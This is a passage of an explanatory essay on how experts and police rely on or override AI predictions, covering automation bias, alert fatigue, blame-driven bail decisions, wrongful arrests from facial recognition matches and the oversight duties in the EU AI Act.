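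The researchers also checked how often the AI turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report on the experiment, gives 38 such cases and 29 in which the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. Judged by the 25% threshold, the AI therefore caused slightly more errors than it corrected, even though it improved the average estimate.

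In those 38 cases, the experts moved about 58% of the way to the AI's wrong estimate without a time limit and 65% with one, but there were too few cases to test the difference reliably. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one week might estimate 23% two weeks later, unaided.

Time pressure also seems to weaken people's preference for advice that agrees with them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which also studied pathologists, found that when time was short, acceptance depended less on how close the AI's estimate was to the expert's own. The experts followed the AI more whether or not it agreed with their judgement. This could make them less biased against surprising advice, but also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

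Other tasks may produce different results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Results could also differ for fraud and money-laundering queues. Jesus and colleagues timed fraud analysts' decisions but did not vary their workload.

### Accepting everything or ignoring everything

The pathologists relied on the AI when they were short of time, while the New York clinicians who received the most reminders ignored more of them. Both responses make sense for someone who can't check each case and has to treat them all alike. Accepting every prediction from a model that is right 92% of the time produces an error in 8% of cases, and so does ignoring every alert from a model whose alerts are right only 8% of the time, as in the earlier fraud example.

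In the rule for checking, q is the chance that the expert would make a mistake without a check. If she would accept the prediction, this is the chance that it is wrong, and if she would ignore it, the chance that it is right. When q is 8%, a check that finds three in four of these mistakes and saves £500 each time it finds one is worth £30 in either case.

A backlog can lead an investigator to ignore alerts she would otherwise pursue. In the earlier fraud example, the alerts were worth pursuing because their 8% chance of being real was above the 5% threshold for an inquiry. If the backlog doubles the cost of an inquiry, the threshold rises above 9% and she should ignore them.

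The effort each response takes also matters. A pathologist who ignores the AI still has to produce an estimate, so accepting its answer saves work. A clinician who accepts a reminder has to order a test or give a vaccine, but can ignore it with a click. Organisations can change how much effort each response takes, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval for some overrides. But if they make it harder to dismiss a prediction without giving staff time to check it, staff are likely to accept more predictions rather than check more of them.

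Surveys of alert fatigue may fail to detect staff who ignore alerts entirely, so a manager who finds little fatigue could wrongly conclude that the alert system is working. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts, and one explained that staff did not rely on those alerts at all.

### Ranking alerts by the value of a check

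In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to rank security alerts by how much they are worth checking, so that analysts can work down the list until they run out of time. The ranking uses fixed formulas and needs no training data. An alert ranks higher if the rule that triggered it is severe, if the same computer or user has recently triggered many alerts or many different kinds, if that kind of alert is rare, and if it doesn't recur at regular intervals, as alerts from harmless automated tasks tend to.

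Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had an average AUC of 92%, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. However, no analysts took part, and the team had created or extended six of the datasets. A single alert of a common kind might also rank so low that nobody would reach it, even if an attacker had triggered it, so analysts would still need to sample from the bottom of the list.

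Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review. When review times and potential losses differ, an analyst should rank alerts by how much value a check adds per minute rather than by how likely they are to be real. In this invented example, an analyst who checks a real fraud recognizes it 75% of the time.

| Alert | Chance it is real | Loss avoided | Minutes to check | Value of the check | Value per minute |
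|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £100 | 10 | £30 | £3.00 |
| B | 10% | £2,000 | 20 | £150 | £7.50 |
| C | 20% | £300 | 5 | £45 | £9.00 |

An analyst with 25 minutes who ranked cases by probability would check A and C, gain £75 on average, and have too little time left for B. She would gain £195 by checking C and B instead. Banks know the size of each payment, so they can estimate these values fairly well. A child protection agency would find it much harder to assign a value to a missed case, and the ranking would depend heavily on that value.

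### Showing fewer alerts

Removing bad alerts gives staff more time for the rest. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the remaining ones more readily. If the redesign kept all the significant alerts, their share would have risen from about one in twelve to about one in three. Acceptance could therefore have improved a great deal without anyone reading the alerts more carefully.

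Repeated alerts are good candidates for removal because the expert has already considered them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. Each additional alert made an override more likely, and clinicians accepted more alerts when a long time had passed between prescriptions. The paper suggests letting clinicians "snooze" an alert for a year. A bank could similarly pause alerts about a customer whom an analyst has just cleared, as long as a new kind of suspicious payment turned them back on.

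Removing an alert is easier than remembering to restore it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions meant to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in rule sets for detecting cyberattacks. An exclusion written for a harmless program could later hide an attack that uses the same program. An expiry date on each exclusion would force someone to reconsider it.

Hospitals have also tried ranking alerts in tiers, requiring clinicians to justify overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each has proved feasible only in single-site studies. Learning from past responses seems the riskiest, because a clinician who wrongly ignores an important warning would train the system to stop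 showing it.

### Asking for a first judgement

An agency could also require experts to record their own judgement before they see the prediction. Experts can then compare the two, and the agency has the record it needs to measure reliance. But the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. In the re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants who recorded their judgement first followed the model at a more appropriate rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

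Recording a judgement before seeing the prediction also takes time. Suppose this step adds five minutes to a case and raises the chance of catching a wrong clearance from 55% to 75%. If 8% of clearances are wrong and each wrong one puts £500 at stake, the step is worth an average of £8 per case. The extra staff time costs £5 in a normal week but £10 in a backlog, so staff would have good reason to skip the step when they are busiest. They might also type in a hasty guess just to reveal the prediction, which would make the agency's record of first judgements worthless.

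When a model chooses which cases an expert sees, the selection partly reveals its predictions, even if the scores are hidden. A crime analyst who opens one of the 20 offences on her list knows that the model ranked it highly. To get an independent judgement, the agency would have to hide the scores, shuffle the list and mix in some offences that the model ranked low. Analysts would then have to read more files, many of them distressing, so it makes sense to do this only for a sample of cases.

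## Who answers for the decision

An expert with time to check a prediction may still accept or override it to protect herself. If a decision goes badly, she may face a disciplinary hearing, a lawsuit or a hostile newspaper story. How much trouble she gets into can depend on whether she followed the model, even when the harm to the victim or suspect is the same.

### How blame moves the bar

Suppose a model recommends closing a case without an inquiry. As in the earlier example, a needless inquiry counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 20, so the expert should open an inquiry if the chance of a real case is above about 5%. The table compares these losses with the personal losses she might face in two invented agencies.

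| | Costs of the case itself | Agency that punishes departing from the model | Agency that punishes following a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless inquiry, after overriding | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Missed case, after following | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Bar for opening an inquiry | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Case with a 20% chance of being real | Open | Close | Open |
| Case with a 3% chance of being real | Close | Close | Open |

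If an agency punishes investigators for departing from the model's recommendation, an investigator may close a case that has a 20% chance of being real, because the recommendation will excuse her if she misses something. At an agency that won't forgive her for trusting a machine, she may investigate a case with only a 3% chance. She may make either mistake even if she understands the prediction perfectly.

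The bar depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so an agency can punish its staff lightly or harshly without distorting their decisions, as long as it punishes each error in proportion to the harm it causes. This is hard to do when the agency rarely finds out about one kind of error.

### Bail judges and a new recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Court staff there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. They could then tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, the law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring method stayed the same, so the change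 gave judges who already knew the risk level no new information about the defendant.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set lenient bail, which required no money, in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised this share by 15 percentage points, while decisions in high-risk cases showed no similar change.

Part of the increase may have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, and the law widened the gap to 12.7 points. The recommendation could have added at most the difference, 6.2 points. Albright estimates that judges had already been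 using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, which implies that the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40%. The range doesn't include the uncertainty in the underlying estimates, which rest on less than three months of data from before the law.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so a judge could easily see that they were low-risk without a tool. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, from 66%.

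Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a person she kept in jail would have behaved well. Suppose she assigns a penalty of 1 to detaining someone and 5 to the blame for a release that goes wrong, and half of the people given money bail stay in jail. Money bail then carries an average penalty of 0.5, so she sets it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release cuts the penalty for blame to 2, because she can point to the legislature, she sets money bail only when the chance is above 25%.

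The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. The judges may instead have done what the legislature said it wanted. Saving effort is a less likely reason, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk". In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". The study also can't show that the extra releases were right, because it doesn't measure what defendants did afterwards.

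A harsh recommendation could make leniency riskier for the official in the same way. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney whose critics called for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. They complained partly that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

Some recommendations seem to offer judges no protection from blame, or none that they want. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pruss describes interviews with 23 judges and court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges routinely ignored a tool that predicted reoffending. Some didn't know that their courts were supposed to use it, so they could hardly have blamed it for their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) also examines how judges use scores to manage their legitimacy, and finds that bureaucratic, legal and political pressures act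 together.

### Liability for taking or refusing advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested more directly who gets the blame, using a medical case. In the study, 2,000 American adults read a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either a standard or an unusual dose of a drug. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less liable if he had followed the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how liable they judged him to be.

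A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a clear reason to accept conventional advice, whether or not it suits the patient. The doctor has no similarly safe choice when the advice is unconventional. The participants stood in for jurors, but they heard no lawyers or expert witnesses and did not deliberate, so a real trial could turn out differently.

Having to answer for a decision can also make people check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had shown automation bias in simulated flights, reported in 2000 that participants made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. In *Bias through Verifiability*, Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023) conclude from this and related research that accountability can lead people either to check more or to look for ways to appear good. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people did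 better on easy tasks when they had to answer for how they decided, and better on difficult tasks when they had to answer for the result.

Investigators' tasks are often difficult, and the results often never become known. A manager can still ask an analyst which files she opened and what she found in them. If he asks only whether she reviewed the prediction, she can learn to say yes regardless of what she did.

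### Conclusions that an analyst can defend

An intelligence analyst often passes her conclusions to people who haven't seen the evidence and who may have to approve surveillance or an arrest. According to *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, an analyst's job includes being able to explain the evidence behind her claims and the reasons for her decisions. A model's score of 0.8 gives her little help in explaining either.

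Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021), in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, define explanation as the process by which people, or people and machines, establish common ground. In their framework, both sides must agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The reasons come at three levels, called cluster, belief and policy. The UK's security and intelligence agencies partly fund CREST, the British research centre that published the report.

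Suppose a model flags a warehouse because the same three phones, a hired van and large cash payments keep appearing there together. These features form a cluster. The analyst's belief is her explanation for the cluster, perhaps that a smuggling group stores goods in the building. Policy connects that belief to an action, such as watching the building for a week instead of raiding it.

The model has supplied only the cluster, and the analyst has to be ready for questions that repeating the score would not answer. A manager may ask why she chose surveillance over a raid. An oversight body may ask whether her belief about smuggling was strong enough to justify the intrusion, and a defence lawyer may ask whether the phones were there at all.

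CREST's short guide *AI and Senior Managers* says that people can be certain what a complicated model's output was, but rarely how the model arrived at it, so the process is hard to defend under scrutiny. People tend to explain the output with their own hunches instead, so an analyst under questioning might sincerely give a reason that played no part in the prediction.

She can avoid most of this difficulty by finding evidence that doesn't depend on the model. If the score led her to a lease in a known smuggler's name, she can defend her conclusion with the lease, without explaining why the model ranked that warehouse first. She would still have to disclose the search if a court needed to know how she found him.

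Analysts cannot defend a decision by citing a high confidence score alone, wherever their agency sets the cut-off. In CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, Baber describes a calculation in which a person with no other information should accept an AI's recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94%. No single figure can suit every decision, because the right cut-off depends on the consequences of error. Analysts also nearly always have other information, or could get some.

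### From lead to arrest

Many police departments have a rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. The software compares a face in an image with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones, so it can produce candidates even if the offender isn't in the database.

The best evidence on whether police follow the rule comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters identified 75 American departments that used the software. Of these, 40 provided records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 had records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. In 15 of the 23, officers arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, mostly against their department's policy.

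The Post's figures show that a written rule often fails to stop uncorroborated arrests, even in departments that keep good records. EFF, an American digital rights group that wants to ban police use of the technology, concludes that officers "routinely ignore protocol", but the figures don't establish this because they count departments rather than arrests. Police can also use the software properly. The Post notes that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators gathered a lot of other evidence, including phone locations and social media posts.

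The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), police failed to check alibis in six of the cases and failed to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two.

One of the eight was Christopher Gatlin. After two men beat a security guard near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask through the software, which returned Gatlin among several candidates. The city's policy warned officers not to use the results as the sole basis for any decision. Eight months after the attack, detectives sought further evidence by showing photographs to the guard, whose brain injury had left him remembering almost nothing. He first put Gatlin's picture aside and pointed to another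 man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to imagine the two men in hats.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge barred prosecutors from using the identification, and they soon dropped the charges. The lead detective admitted in court that the method used to identify Gatlin had not been reliable.

Even a properly run line-up would have added less evidence than it seemed to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the software's candidate is the offender. Suppose also that a witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time, and 10% of the time picks an innocent suspect whom police found by other means. An identification would then raise the probability to 72%. But the software chose this candidate because he looks like the offender. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the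 time, the identification raises the probability only to 34%.

A detective who compares the two faces himself has the same problem, because the resemblance he sees is what produced the match. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed tainted line-ups. They write for the ACLU, which represents some of the people arrested.

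Their newest case shows how police can receive a facial recognition match without being told that it came from software. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraud suspect. He told detectives in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Those detectives could hardly apply a rule about software matches if they didn't know they had one. Williams spent six months in jail, although she lived in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland, and had social media posts that would have shown where she was.

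Defendants and courts may not know either. The Washington Post reports in its later summary of the investigation that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The police complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Robert Dillon alleges in a lawsuit that an officer left evidence in Dillon's favour out of a warrant application, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Unless officers disclose how they identified a suspect, the judge who signs the warrant can't ask whether they checked the match.

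### Two police forces and one match

The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, had spent months in jail. She sued the city of Fargo and a detective that September. Police had run the photograph from a fake identity card through facial recognition software, which matched it to her. According to the lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The Fargo detective sought a warrant. The suit says he didn't check her travel or financial records, and ignored the fact that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the bank's footage doesn't.

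If the account is right, the two forces responded differently to the same prediction. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that West Fargo and state policies barred officers from relying on a match alone. This suggests that such a rule can work where officers take it seriously, although the forces may also have differed in training, workload or the pressure to solve the thefts. The city of Fargo has acknowledged investigative errors. Lipps is seeking punitive damages from the detective personally.

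Police in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on facial recognition. A casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, but Killinger was carrying identity documents in a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that a new officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could settle the matter. The officer dismissed the documents because he suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. In January 2026, the officer testified that he took full responsibility for the arrest.

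He made the arrest, but his sergeant had ordered it and his force had given him no rule. Hondrich and Ruschemeier use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who must take responsibility beyond their capabilities in a system they only partly control. CREST's guide for managers makes those who manage the process accountable for it, rather than the users or developers.

Until recently, American officers had little sign that courts would hold them personally liable for trusting a face recognition match. Detroit and Woodbridge, New Jersey, each paid $300,000 to settle a wrongful-arrest claim. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective in Florence, whose police department was one of the 15 in the Post's investigation. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the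 Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The case has not reached a verdict, but the ruling increases the legal risk for officers who act on an unchecked match.

Detroit's 2024 settlement also bars police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. This rule specifies what doesn't count as corroboration, whereas a general warning leaves officers to decide. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, all before the settlement. Three cases in about four years are too few to show that the rule works, particularly when many wrongful arrests probably never become public.

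By September 2026 there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Nobody knows how many searches or correct arrests there were, so these cases can't show how often police misuse matches. They are better evidence of what goes wrong when nobody checks a match, since many of the missing checks were as simple as asking where the suspect had been.

### A football match that never happened

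British police had a failure of this kind with a generative AI assistant. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, relying on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The force's report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the false match came from an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft Copilot. An official review also found confirmation bias in how the force had gathered its evidence. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

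Anyone could have checked the false item by looking up West Ham's past fixtures, but nobody caught it before the report reached the committee. The committee's members had no reason to suspect that the match had never taken place and that the claim came from software. The false item was probably not the only reason for the ban, since the report contained other disputed claims, including some about earlier violence in Amsterdam.

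The error hurt Guildford more than a bad citation would normally hurt an analyst, partly because he had given Parliament a wrong account of it. If the report had recorded where each item came from, he could have avoided giving that wrong account, and the committee could have seen which claims to check first.

### Oversight in European law and British policy

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

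The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone by their face in camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate. Police also can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on a search of recorded material.

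These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many police forces in the EU therefore don't yet have to meet them. A bank's fraud alerts may never be subject to them, because the Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk category for credit scoring.

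The UK's National Police Chiefs' Council published the Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing in 2023. In it, police chiefs commit their forces to using AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, but it is not a law. It had been in place for two years when West Midlands Police wrote its report on the Maccabi supporters.

The government also wants AI to free officers from paperwork, and claims savings of up to 6 million hours, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. But some of that paperwork makes decisions accountable. An officer who records what a search returned, which candidates she rejected and how she checked the rest has more forms to fill in, but a court can later find out whether she checked the results.

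### Whether a duty to review produces real review

Critics argue that a required human reviewer may protect the organisation more than the person under investigation. Hondrich and Ruschemeier contend that legally required human involvement does not ensure meaningful review and lets manufacturers and users of these systems avoid responsibility. European data protection law tightly restricts fully automated decisions but regulates decision support much less. An agency can therefore escape the stricter rules by having a person approve each output, even though people are poor at passively monitoring machines.

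At a minimum, they require that the reviewer can verify the output. This depends on the system, the reviewer and the circumstances, and they argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Even a trained analyst can't review a case properly if she has only 30 seconds or sees only the score. The AI Act, which became law after they wrote, includes a duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. That only partly meets their objection, because an officer who knows about automation bias can still find that two faces look alike.

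The strongest argument for keeping a human reviewer is that reviewers sometimes refuse to act on a model's output. West Fargo's officers reportedly declined to act on the match that put Lipps in jail, and Allegheny County's call workers often overrode faulty scores. A duty to review also gives an injured person something to cite in court, as in the Kentucky case. Hondrich and Ruschemeier want the law to define what a meaningful review requires, and they don't propose dropping the reviewer.

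An agency can test whether its reviewers are checking a model's matches by counting how many they reject. If 5% of the matches are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those, she should reject about five in every 200, and the chance that she rejects none is less than 1%. A reviewer who approves 200 in a row is therefore probably not checking, unless the model is much more accurate than the agency thinks. Rejecting five doesn't prove that a reviewer is checking, because she could have chosen them at random.

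Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. If each would accept a false match 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would accept it 9% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, the figure stays at 30%. Two people comparing the same pair of similar faces are also likely to make the same mistake, so the second reviewer would do better to check where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

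A stronger test is to slip some matches with known answers into the queue and count how many false ones the reviewers catch. The agency would also need to include true matches and hold staff accountable for both kinds of error. If it disciplined them only for accepting false matches, they would soon learn to reject almost everything.
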